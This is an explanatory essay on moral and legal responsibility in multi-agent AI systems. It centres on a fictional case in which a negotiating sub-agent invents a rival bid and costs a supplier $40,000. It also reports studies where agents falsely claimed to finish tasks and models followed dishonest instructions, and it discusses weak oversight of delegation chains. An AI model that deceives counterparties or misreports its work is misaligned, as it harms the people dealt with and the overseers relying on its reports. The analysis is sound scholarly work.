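# Moral and legal responsibility in AI systems made of orchestrators, sub-agents and human operators

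## What are these systems made of, and what does responsibility require?

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents work on one task. Engineers now mostly use "AI agent" to mean a language model that works in a loop with tools such as web search, email or a payment service, choosing each step based on the last. Usually, a person or organisation, called the operator, gives a goal to an agent called the orchestrator. The orchestrator splits the goal into tasks and assigns them to other agents, called sub-agents, which may pass parts of their tasks to further agents. The delegation chain is the path along which a task and the authority to do it pass. The developers are the organisations that built the models and agents in the chain, and one chain can involve several developers.

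When such a system does harm, asking who is responsible can mean asking who caused the harm, whose job it was to prevent it, who deserves blame or who has to pay. Philosophers and lawyers worked out their answers for individual people, and later for companies, but a delegation chain does not closely resemble either. The person who wanted the result did not choose the steps, and the agent that took the harmful step may be a program that nobody can sensibly blame.

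### How one task travels

One well-documented case is the research feature of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A user types a question. A lead agent, the orchestrator, plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory file, because the system cuts off its working text beyond 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It then creates sub-agents and writes each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. The sub-agents search in parallel, assess what they find and return their findings to the lead agent, which combines them and decides whether to create more sub-agents. When the lead agent has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims to their sources, and the user receives the answer.

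The user appears in this sequence only at the beginning and the end. Everything in between comes from the orchestrator, including the wording of each sub-agent's instructions. When early versions of the orchestrator wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The orchestrator also couldn't correct a sub-agent that had started badly, because in the 2025 design it waited for the whole batch to finish. Anthropic also found that agents behave differently from run to run on identical prompts, so running a task again may not show what happened the first time.

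*SemaClaw* (2026) describes a design for personal AI agents in which the orchestrator receives a sub-agent's result without the reasoning that led to it, and doesn't need information about how the sub-agent works internally. The reasoning is left out deliberately. If every sub-agent returned its full reasoning, the orchestrator's working text would grow with the task and the orchestrator's own reasoning would get worse. But leaving it out makes it harder to find out later why a sub-agent did what it did, because the orchestrator that gave the order never received that information.

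Even less is visible when the sub-agent belongs to another company. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in April 2025, standardises such handoffs. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, explains that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. The client receives a card describing the agent's skills, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, but has no access to the agent's tools, memory or plans. Two of the nine states are pauses, one for more input and one for authorisation, and these are natural places for a person to step in. But the request goes back to the program that sent the task, which in a chain is often another AI agent, so a person learns of it only if the orchestrator passes it up.

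Longer chains are harder to monitor. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, considers an agent A that delegates to B, which delegates part of the work to C. A has an agreement with B, and B has one with C, but A may have none with C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier to A. The paper proposes that B check C's work and send A a signed report, so that A monitors how well B monitors C. It also proposes that each agent pass on only the permissions that the smaller task needs. These designs are for a market of agents that does not yet exist in that form. Tomašev and colleagues say that the execution of tasks between AI agents is currently too opaque for robust oversight.

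Srinivasan argues in a 2026 blog post on liability for multi-agent systems that when an orchestrator picks sub-agents from several companies during a task, no human has chosen that combination, and the company that deployed the system may not know which agents took part. She describes the exchanges between agents as typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct. She gives no figures for this generalisation, and it does not hold everywhere. Anthropic added full tracing to its research system and used it to diagnose failures, but it had built all the agents itself and could record them.

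A person can still be involved at several points. The operator sets the goal and the permissions at the start. The system may stop for approval before an irreversible step, such as a payment or a signature, and Tomašev and colleagues would make that approval compulsory. A sub-agent or an orchestrator may escalate a problem to a person. Someone may also inspect the result afterwards, when some of the harm may already have happened.

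### The packaging contract

In a fictional case, a purchasing manager tells an orchestrator to cut her company's packaging costs by 10%. The orchestrator assigns the talks with a packaging supplier to a negotiating sub-agent from another vendor, and the review of the draft contract to three reviewing sub-agents. During the talks, the negotiating sub-agent invents a lower bid from a rival and tells the supplier about it. The supplier lowers its price to keep the order. The three reviewing sub-agents vote, the company signs the contract, and the supplier loses $40,000.

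The manager and her employer are the operators here. There are at least two developers, the firm that built the orchestrator and the vendor of the negotiating sub-agent. The supplier is outside the chain and bears the loss. No human in the story lied or asked for a lie.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to AI systems, separating causal responsibility, the responsibilities of a role, moral responsibility and legal liability. In the packaging case, these four can fall on different parties.

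Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. We may suppose that the manager's goal, the invented bid, the supplier's wish to keep the order and the signature on the contract were together enough to produce the $40,000 loss, and that the others would not have been enough without the bid. The negotiating sub-agent's message is therefore a cause of the loss. So are the manager's instruction and the supplier's wish to keep the order, though nobody would blame the supplier for that wish. Most events have many causes under this test, and finding one does not settle who is to blame.

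The responsibilities of a role are the tasks and duties that come with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility gives the example of a lawyer, who has a responsibility to her client before she has done anything. The reviewing sub-agents have the task of checking the contract. According to Porter and colleagues, an AI component can have only tasks, because a moral duty needs a moral agent to bear it and a legal duty needs a legal person. The manager can have both moral and legal duties, and she can have them without being at fault when something goes wrong. Suppose her job includes checking every negotiation, and the file contains a forged quotation that would have fooled any careful buyer. She had a duty to check the negotiation, but she is not to blame for the resulting harm. The duty itself may also be a bad one. Porter and colleagues ask that a duty be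 clear, suited to its context, achievable with the means its holder has, and free of conflict with her other duties, and a duty to read every message that a hundred sub-agents exchange in an afternoon is not achievable.

Blameworthiness, the part of moral responsibility that matters most here, means being a fitting target of blame for a particular act or outcome. A person can be blameworthy even when there is no legal claim against them. Suppose the manager learns before signing that the rival bid is false and keeps quiet, but a lucky change in the price of cardboard means the supplier loses nothing. She is still to blame for keeping quiet, but the supplier could not sue her for negligence because it suffered no harm. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm.

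A party can also be legally liable without deserving blame. Manufacturers can be strictly liable for defective products, which means nobody has to prove that they were careless. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for a wrong done by another who acts on its behalf, typically an employer for an employee. If a human negotiator employed by the company had invented the bid, the company might have had to pay even if its directors had trained him well and knew nothing of it. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability. That condition suits negligence but fits vicarious liability less well, since an employer can owe compensation for a harm to which no fault of its own contributed.

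In the vicarious liability case, the human negotiator has committed a wrong for which the law can hold his employer liable. The negotiating sub-agent is not a legal person, so it is unclear whether it can commit a wrong that would make someone else liable in this way. Whether it deserves blame is a separate question. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, points out that legal personhood is a formal status that the law can give to anything it chooses to treat as a holder of rights or duties, including companies. A legislature could therefore make a sub-agent liable, but legislation could not make it able to understand why lying to a supplier is wrong.

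### When blame is fitting

Philosophers usually name control and knowledge as the two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), which compares autonomous machines with organisations, gives three conditions. The agent must be a moral agent, must have performed the act or caused the outcome, and must have known, or been in a position where it should have known, that the act was wrong or the outcome unacceptable.

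The first condition relies on a distinction between minimal and moral agents. A minimal agent has states such as beliefs, desires or intentions that are about something, and it can reason, decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat self-driving cars as minimal agents and companies as moral ones, though they call this a working hypothesis and also explore the reverse.

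The manager is clearly a moral agent, and her instruction helped cause the loss, but she did not know about the invented bid. The negotiating sub-agent produced the false statement and, in whatever sense a program has information, had the information that no rival had bid, but its moral agency is very doubtful. Each meets conditions that the other may fail. A single agent must meet all the conditions to be blameworthy, so the two cannot be combined into one blameworthy party.

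How hard it is to excuse the manager depends on what knowledge blame requires, which is still disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* separates the debate over whether blame for wrongdoing requires awareness of the wrongdoing from the debate over whether responsibility for consequences requires foreseeing them. If blame requires awareness, the manager is excused unless she knowingly chose earlier not to look. If it is enough that she could and should have been aware, we have to ask what a competent buyer knows about automated negotiators and whether a sudden price cut should have made her curious. Under this second standard, more people in a delegation chain can be blamed, because most of them don't know most of what happens in it. Blame also depends more on what each role can reasonably require of the person in it.

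Even where the conditions seem to hold, three sorts of fact can defeat blame, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks keep them apart:

- **Justification.** A stronger obligation overrides the one that the agent failed to meet. Their example is a person who breaks a promise to help a friend move because his mother needs urgent care. In the packaging case, a manager who had promised the supplier a renewal would be justified in breaking the promise if its boxes turned out to be unsafe.
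- **Excuse.** The act was wrong, but something in the situation removes the blame, such as coercion, dizziness or ignorance that is not the agent's own fault. The manager whom the forged quotation fooled has an excuse.
- **Exemption.** The agent lacks enough moral control to be a target of blame at all, as a young child does. If the negotiating sub-agent cannot respond to moral reasons, this is the heading under which it escapes.

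An excuse covers one occasion and leaves the person open to blame on the next, whereas an exemption lasts as long as the incapacity does. Whether an excuse holds also depends on how the person came to need it. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he can be blamed for not arranging another way home while he was sober. A manager who turned off the system's logs to save money is in a similar position if she later pleads that she saw no warning in the logs.

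### A component, the whole system, or the people around it

One candidate for responsibility is a single AI component, most obviously the negotiating sub-agent. Porter and colleagues rule this out from the start because, in their view, AI systems are not voluntary actors and cannot choose to do anything other than what they do. Their framework assumes this and does not argue for it at length. A leading theory, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, instead holds that responsibility requires guidance control, which means that the act comes from the agent's own mechanism and that this mechanism responds to reasons. According to the abstract of *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms*, guidance control does not require that the agent could have done something else. John Locke's example of a man in a locked room shows the appeal of this view. The man doesn't know the door is locked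 and stays because he enjoys the company, so he stays for his own reasons even though he could not have left.

If guidance control is the right standard, a sub-agent is not excused from blame just because its weights and prompt made its output inevitable. An objection to blaming it would have to show that the process that produced the false bid was not the sub-agent's own, or that it would have run the same way whatever moral reasons there were against the bid. This is partly a factual question that experiments can inform, but how responsive to moral reasons the process must be remains in dispute.

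The system as a whole might also be responsible. A company can make a decision that none of its members individually supports, because the decision comes from a procedure. Companies are the standard example of a group agent, which is an organised group that acts on its own goals and beliefs. If the orchestrator, the negotiator and the reviewers together formed a group agent, the system might have cheated the supplier even though none of its components can bear the blame. Fourie classes the moral agency of non-human groups as contested and that of individual non-human agents as controversial, by which he means even less accepted. However, the moral agency of groups is more accepted in good part because of companies, which have human members who understand moral reasons. A system made only of AI components would need another source of that understanding.

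That leaves the people around the system: the manager, her employer, and the developers of the orchestrator and the sub-agents. They are beyond dispute moral agents, or organisations made up of them, and existing law provides ways to hold them responsible. But each is far enough removed from the act to have a plausible excuse. If all the excuses hold, the case may be a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting and no human being can be blamed for it. (They go on to argue that no case can meet both conditions.) A loss of $40,000 with nobody to blame could therefore be plain bad luck. To establish that it is a gap, one must also show that blame for the invented bid is fitting.

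## How much control do the human operators have?

The manager in the packaging case started the purchase and could have refused to sign the contract, so she controlled some of what happened. It is less clear that she controlled the invented bid, which matters most for blame. Philosophers and engineers call this the problem of "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report by the organisation Article 36 on British weapons, and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition.

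The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed an influential account of human control. They extended Fischer and Ravizza's concept of guidance control, which concerns the mechanism behind one person's decisions, to the machines through which people act. On their view, a person can control an outcome without directing each step or watching it happen, but only if two conditions are met, tracking and tracing.

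### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition when it responds to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a thermometer, whose mercury responds to changes in temperature but not to changes in humidity alone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes tracking as a counterfactual relation, in which a system tracks a reason if a change in that reason would have changed what the system did. One good result is therefore weak evidence of tracking, because the system might have produced it even if the reasons had been different.

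The manager wanted cheaper packaging, and the system responded to that. If she had asked for 5% instead of 10%, the negotiating sub-agent would probably have settled sooner. Suppose she also cared about dealing honestly with suppliers. We can test whether the system tracked this by imagining the same purchase under a manager who didn't mind lying. If the sub-agent would have sent the same false message for both managers, the system did not track honesty. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe someone who always accepts a new job just because the salary is higher. That person tracks money but not necessarily the rewards of the work itself, much as the negotiating sub-agent tracked the price.

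Some reasons concern a single action, while others, such as plans, values and the duties of a role, concern a whole course of action. Baum and colleagues take this distinction from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who illustrate it with a self-driving car. The car may slow down and merge at the right moments but fail to follow the passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. In the packaging case, a lower price was a reason to send that particular message, and a policy of honest dealing was a reason against the way the sub-agent negotiated.

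Philosophers also disagree about which reasons count. Herman Veluwenkamp, whose view Baum and colleagues adopt, argues that a system must respond to the reasons that really count for or against an act, not just to those that move the person in charge. If the manager privately hoped for a lie, the system would have done what she wanted without responding to the reasons against lying, so on Veluwenkamp's view it would not have been under meaningful control. She would still be an obvious person to blame, so a lack of meaningful human control doesn't show that no human is blameworthy.

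The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that their negotiating sub-agent sometimes invents facts, but regard honesty towards suppliers as the customer's concern. The manager accepts that she has to answer for the purchase, but doesn't know about the invented facts. Tracing fails because no single person has both the technical and the moral understanding. The vendor could fix this by warning her, but this is harder if the orchestrator chooses the vendor during the task, because the vendor may not know whom to warn.

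Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a stricter requirement, which they admit may go beyond the original account. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time. It should also be easy to work back from any consequence to the human decisions behind it, so people must record those decisions. If the company can't find out who allowed the orchestrator to hire outside negotiators, tracing fails under this requirement, even if that person decided carefully.

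### Ability, authority and responsibility

A person may understand a system well and still be unable to change what it does. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore adopt a rule from research on human-machine systems by Flemisch and colleagues, which amounts to:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes skill, information, tools and enough time to act. Authority is the degree to which the system's design allows someone to exercise control. Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. A driver who gets a warning at the last second has the authority to steer but little ability to avoid the crash. A hiring manager who signs off on an AI system's recommendations without taking a real part in the assessment is in a similar position.

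The table applies this to the packaging case. It assumes that the manager signs the contract herself. It also assumes that the orchestrator, the reviewing sub-agents and the manager see the price and the draft contract but not the messages to the supplier.

| Step | Who had authority | Who had the information | Who could have stopped the harm in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor builds the negotiating sub-agent | The vendor | The vendor knew the sub-agent's general behaviour, but not this deal | The vendor, by training against false claims or filtering them out |
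| The manager sets the goal | The manager | The manager knew the target, but not the methods | The manager, by forbidding false claims or asking to approve messages |
| The orchestrator assigns the talks | The orchestrator, using the manager's authority | The orchestrator had the task it wrote, but not the sub-agent's plans | The orchestrator, by setting narrower limits |
| The sub-agent sends the false bid | The sub-agent, within its task | Only the sub-agent | Only the sub-agent, unless someone had set up a check on outgoing messages |
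| The reviewers vote | The reviewing sub-agents, over their recommendation only | The reviewers had the contract, but not the messages | It was too late to stop the lie, but the reviewers could have advised against signing |
| The company signs | The manager | The manager had the price and the vote, but not the messages | It was too late to stop the lie, but the manager could have prevented the loss |

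After the talks began, no human could have stopped the lie unless someone had already set up a check. The manager had the authority to prevent the loss until she signed, but she lacked the information that would have given her a reason to refuse.

She may still be responsible. The rule is a guide for designing systems, and a company that follows it would either give her access to the messages and time to read them, or not make her solely responsible for how the talks went. She may also have made herself unable to prevent the failure, as in the earlier example of the switched-off logs. If her employer had instead denied her access to the messages, it would have exposed her to blame for a failure she could not prevent.

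### How authority passes down the chain

AI developers publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Anthropic's rules for Claude, in a document it calls a constitution, name three parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to, in rough order of trust: Anthropic, operators and users. Anthropic uses "operators" to mean the companies and individuals who access Claude through its programming interface, usually to build products. Under these definitions, the manager might count only as a user.

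Under these rules, a party's role depends on its position in the conversation, not on whether it is a human or a program. An instance of Claude that directs others as sub-agents has the authority of an operator or a user over them. What the sub-agents send back counts as information, even if it contains instructions, so a sub-agent that has read a malicious web page can't give the orchestrator orders. Likewise, a reviewing sub-agent that discovered the false bid could report it but could not order the orchestrator to stop the purchase.

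OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a comparable scheme called the Chain of Command. It gives each instruction from OpenAI, developers or users an authority level, which helps the model resolve conflicts. The scheme also covers instructions that leave much unsaid, where OpenAI expects an agent to fill in the details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The manager's instruction, "Cut packaging costs by 10%", is of this kind, and it left open most of the decisions that affected the supplier.

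An orchestrator can have authority over a sub-agent without seeing its reasoning, because that authority comes from the orchestrator's place in the chain. It may assign, limit and end the sub-agent's task, just as a client may dismiss a lawyer whose arguments he cannot follow. In OpenAI's multi-agent system, the main agent has tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt sub-agents. The power to interrupt is useful only if the main agent has some sign that something is wrong. If a sub-agent returns only its finished result, that sign may come after the harm. OpenAI also promotes the feature as a way to run several sub-agents at once, which saves time but leaves more activity to monitor.

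Such an orchestrator has more authority than ability under the rule of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. They also hold that only humans can bear responsibility, so people must answer for how the orchestrator uses its authority. Anthropic's rules show how authority and responsibility can be separated. Companies that use Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms by accepting Anthropic's usage policies. An orchestrator may occupy an operator's position towards its sub-agents, but it does not accept any responsibility by doing so, and the people who set up the system remain responsible.

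These rules describe how developers intend authority to work, and models may not always follow them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic says publishing it lets people distinguish Claude's intended behaviours from unintended ones. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. If the negotiating sub-agent ran on Claude, the invented bid would go against these intentions. We would need tests or records of real negotiations to learn how often that happens.

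An article in Lawfare criticises Anthropic for downplaying where the power to shape AI behaviour lies. The criticism is relevant to the packaging case because the developer that trained the negotiating sub-agent influenced how it bargains long before the manager gave her instruction, and so had some of the control she lacked.

### How closely people supervise agents

In practice, many people supervise less than these rules allow. Anthropic says in its constitution that operators who deploy Claude to talk with users often don't monitor the conversation as it happens, and that some run automated pipelines with no human user. In usage data that the company published in February 2026 on its coding agent, Claude Code, experienced users let the agent act without approving each step more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. A person who interrupts must have been paying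 some attention, so approving fewer steps doesn't necessarily mean giving up supervision. But a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, unlike the manager, who could not have unsent the message to the supplier.

Records of human approval can also mislead. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, proposes a standard format for recording automated decisions, including any human override. He concedes that such a record cannot show whether the human review was substantive or just a formality. If the manager had clicked "approve" on a hundred messages in ten minutes, the log would contain a hundred approvals. Solozobov also argues that when agents delegate work across the interfaces between companies, both the decision and the evidence needed to reconstruct it become fragmented. The paper analyzes system designs and leaves some of its main predictions for later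 testing.

The manager discussed so far wanted an honest purchase but could not ensure it. Delegation may also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants could earn more by misreporting the results of die rolls. Some reported the results themselves, while others delegated this to a machine by writing explicit rules, choosing the data from which it would learn, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Participants asked for more cheating when they chose training data or set a general goal than when they had to tell the machine exactly what to do, whether delegation was compulsory or optional.

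Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for large language models and for human agents. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

A vague goal can therefore be a way to ask for dishonesty without saying so. So the instruction "cut costs by 10%" is less innocent if the manager could guess how the system would reach the target. But the experiments don't show that everyone who sets a vague goal wants to cheat, or that an agent will cheat for someone who wants an honest result. They also used a simple reporting task, without the several layers of delegation that separate the manager from the supplier.

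### Is an operator like a commander?

People are often responsible for acts they neither perform nor watch. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and argues that they can be morally responsible because they are in command. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm compares people who use self-driving cars and autonomous weapons to the senior partner in a collaboration. The machine may be a limited kind of agent, but humans set its goals, supervise it and can stop it, so Nyholm looks for responsibility among the humans.

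The manager fits this description fairly well. She set the goal, the orchestrator worked for her, and she could have called off the purchase. If these facts are enough for control, the complexity of the chain does not excuse her, just as the number of officers between a general and his soldiers does not excuse him.

Commanders rely on more than the power to give and cancel orders. Baum and colleagues point out that people who delegate to other people depend on training, shared knowledge of the organisation and conversation. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he understands why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. An AI agent may give a good answer to the same question, but the conversation may not change how it tends to act. A human subordinate can also recognise that an order is wrong and refuse it, while experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that language models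 are less likely to refuse.

It also matters which outcome the person in command is supposed to control. The manager controlled whether her company negotiated with the supplier at all. She did not control whether the negotiation included a lie, unless an order from her to be honest would have reached the negotiating sub-agent and changed its behaviour. Her power to stop the purchase doesn't close this gap, because she had no reason to use it. Setting the goal and being able to stop the system are therefore enough to make her answerable for starting a risky process if she knew or should have known the risk. They are not enough to give her control over every wrong that the system commits in the process. (In the law of agency, a right to control someone's work can matter even when nobody uses it.)

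### Setting the terms in advance

A person who cannot watch every step may be able to exercise more control before the system starts. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. They argue that approving an agent's actions one by one defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing its overall record later comes too late to prevent some harms. They imagine a research-group leader whose AI secretary declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a sensible reason, but over a week the secretary mostly turns down students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. She would object to this pattern, but she could not detect it from any single refusal.

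Their remedy is a "normative agenda", a document in which the person states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should take into account, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. In the packaging case, the manager might write that the saving matters less than keeping a reliable supplier, that sub-agents may quote only bids on file, and that the talks must pause if the supplier suddenly makes a large concession. The pause would let her check the messages while she could still prevent the loss. After each purchase, she would compare the record with the agenda and revise the agenda to cover anything she had failed to foresee.

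This proposal would give her more control only if the agent's behaviour changed when the agenda changed and the record was readable. Baum and colleagues note that a million machine-readable justifications would not be enough if no human could read them. They cite a test of working agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether current designs can meet these demands, and conclude that if a high-risk system cannot, its users should wait before deploying it.

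The agenda could also become paperwork that creates an illusion of control. A company could write one, schedule inspections and file the records without changing anything its agents do. Baum and colleagues reply that the person in charge remains answerable whether or not she has completed the formal steps, meaning that affected people can demand an explanation from her even for a harm that was not her fault. The supplier could ask the manager how the false bid came about, and she would owe the supplier an answer. She would be open to blame only if she could neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse.

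Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and leave systems with several principals, or with agents that negotiate jointly, for later work. The packaging case shows why the account is difficult to extend. The manager's agenda reaches the negotiating sub-agent only through the orchestrator, which may leave out the rule about real bids when it writes the task. She could find the omission in the orchestrator's logs, if her company kept them. The vendor may also have given the sub-agent instructions that neither she nor the orchestrator could see, such as to press for the lowest price by any available argument.

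## Do orchestrators and sub-agents have intentions?

The vendor's hidden instructions could change how we judge the invented bid. If they allowed any available argument, the bid looks like a means the sub-agent used to reach a goal. If the sub-agent had instead mistaken an expired quotation for a current one, the message would have misled the supplier just as badly, but nothing in the system would have been trying to mislead anyone. We usually judge a liar more harshly than somebody who makes an honest mistake, and the two differ in what they intend.

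### Reasons, plans and side effects

One of the two main philosophical accounts of intention concerns the reasons for which someone acts. Elizabeth Anscombe proposed in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional when we can ask "Why?" about it in the sense that calls for the agent's reason. Donald Davidson added in a 1963 paper that a reason combines something the agent wants with a belief about how to get it, and that the two must cause the action. A human negotiator who invents a rival bid may want a lower price and believe that the bid will get him one. On Davidson's account, he acts for that reason only if this desire and belief caused him to invent the bid.

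The other account comes from Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and treats an intention as a commitment to a plan. A buyer who intends to sign a contract on Friday has to work out the steps, such as getting a draft by Wednesday. She rules out options that conflict with signing, checks whether she is on course, and doesn't reconsider without a good reason. A desire doesn't constrain her like this, since she can want to sign and also want to wait. Computer scientists often use Cohen and Levesque's short definition of intention as "choice with commitment", which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats. An agent could fit the first account but not the second. For example, a cat that pounces on a bird acts for something like a reason but probably doesn't commit to plans for the future.

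Both accounts distinguish an agent's aim from the side effects it merely foresees. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, although we can blame him for both. In the packaging case, the aim was the lower price. If the sub-agent has intentions at all, it also intended the supplier to believe in the rival bid, because that belief was its means to the lower price. The supplier's loss is almost the same thing as the lower price, but it is a side effect, because the sub-agent would have met its target just as well if a paper mill had refunded the difference to the supplier.

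### The functional view

Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays in a system, whether the system consists of neurons or computer chips. List's definition of an intentional agent in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* fits this view. Such an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. The negotiating sub-agent seems to qualify because it tracks the supplier's offers, has a target price, and bases its messages on both.

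This description might be just a convenient way of talking, as when people say a thermostat "tries" to keep a room warm. List discusses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which something is an intentional agent if treating it as one lets us make many useful predictions. List also argues for taking such descriptions of companies literally. If we can't explain something's behavior without ascribing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has them, just as physicists have a reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. A thermostat fails this standard because a short physical explanation is enough. An engineer could in principle calculate each word of the sub-agent's message from the model's weights, but the calculation would not explain why the false bid appeared just when the supplier hesitated.

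The functional argument needs two premises. The first is that any state that does the job of a belief or goal is one, and the second is that something in the sub-agent does that job. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) supports part of the second premise. It reviews the main theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argues that language models meet key conditions of each. Even if both premises are true, meeting List's definition would establish only that the sub-agent has beliefs and goals. These may be enough for an intention on Davidson's account, but it would take further evidence to show that the sub-agent has the commitments Bratman describes. List also holds that moral agency requires more than intentional agency, so the sub-agent could intend to deceive the supplier without being an appropriate target of blame.

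### Does the message mean anything to the sub-agent?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects the idea that doing the right job is enough. The argument relies on "intentionality", the philosophical term for the way a state is about something, which covers beliefs and perceptions as well as intentions. A person who sees a dog in the yard has a thought about the dog that means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality, because the number is about the temperature only to the people who read it. If the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake about anything. Keshet's argument then runs as follows:

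1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and a capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard actions as their own.
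5. Transformers are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

On this view, the message about the rival bid had meaning for the supplier but not for the sub-agent, which had no commitment to deceive anyone.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting deliberate deception with harm caused during an epileptic seizure. Negligence fits this premise less well, because we may blame a driver for an accident she caused by forgetting to check her mirror, even though she had not committed herself to anything. The second premise faces an objection from Dennett, who argued that human intentionality is also derived, because natural selection gave our brain states their functions much as engineers gave the thermometer its function. If Dennett is right, the second premise excuses humans too. Keshet doesn't claim that physical systems cannot have intrinsic intentionality, and so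 has to show what transformers in particular lack.

The fourth premise is meant to do this. Keshet argues that transformers learn statistical patterns in text without access to the things the words refer to. But Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about these models' internals make it increasingly hard to describe them as mere imitators of linguistic patterns. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. Models don't sample their own outputs while they learn to predict the next word of existing text, but developers usually then train agents further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An internal state that survived because it led to lower prices might have the function of lowering prices, much as a heart has the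 function of pumping blood.

Even if a sub-agent's message has a function, the sub-agent may not mean anything by it. Grindrod proposes that a language model's words refer to the world because of the function they perform. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if this were true, it would not show that the model refers to anything intentionally. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and argues that language models can't have even the implicit intentions that speakers use to settle what an ambiguous word refers to. If that is right, the sub-agent did not lie, because it did not assert anything. The supplier was still misled, because it read the message as it would read any other.

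*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, tested a small part of the ability to regard an action as one's own. The researchers inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model while it was running and checked whether the model reported it. In some scenarios, models detected the concept and named it correctly. They could also, to some extent, recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they had read. Although answering for an action requires much more than recalling a state, the result is some evidence that models have at least limited access to what they do.

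Keshet therefore states the fourth premise more firmly than the evidence allows, though none of these experiments shows that a message means anything to the sub-agent that sends it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, which more experiments may not resolve. The argument is also about responsibility, which requires more than intention. Even if the sub-agent intended to deceive the supplier, Keshet could be right that it can't be blamed, just as we don't blame a cat for killing a bird.

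### Does sampling rule out choice?

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. Suppose that when the supplier hesitates, the model gives a 70% probability to a message with the false bid and 30% to an honest one. In effect, which message the supplier receives depends on a random number. Keshet argues that this is not a choice, because randomness makes the message unpredictable without making it the sub-agent's own. This seems right, and it applies to people too, since a random twitch in someone's arm is not a decision.

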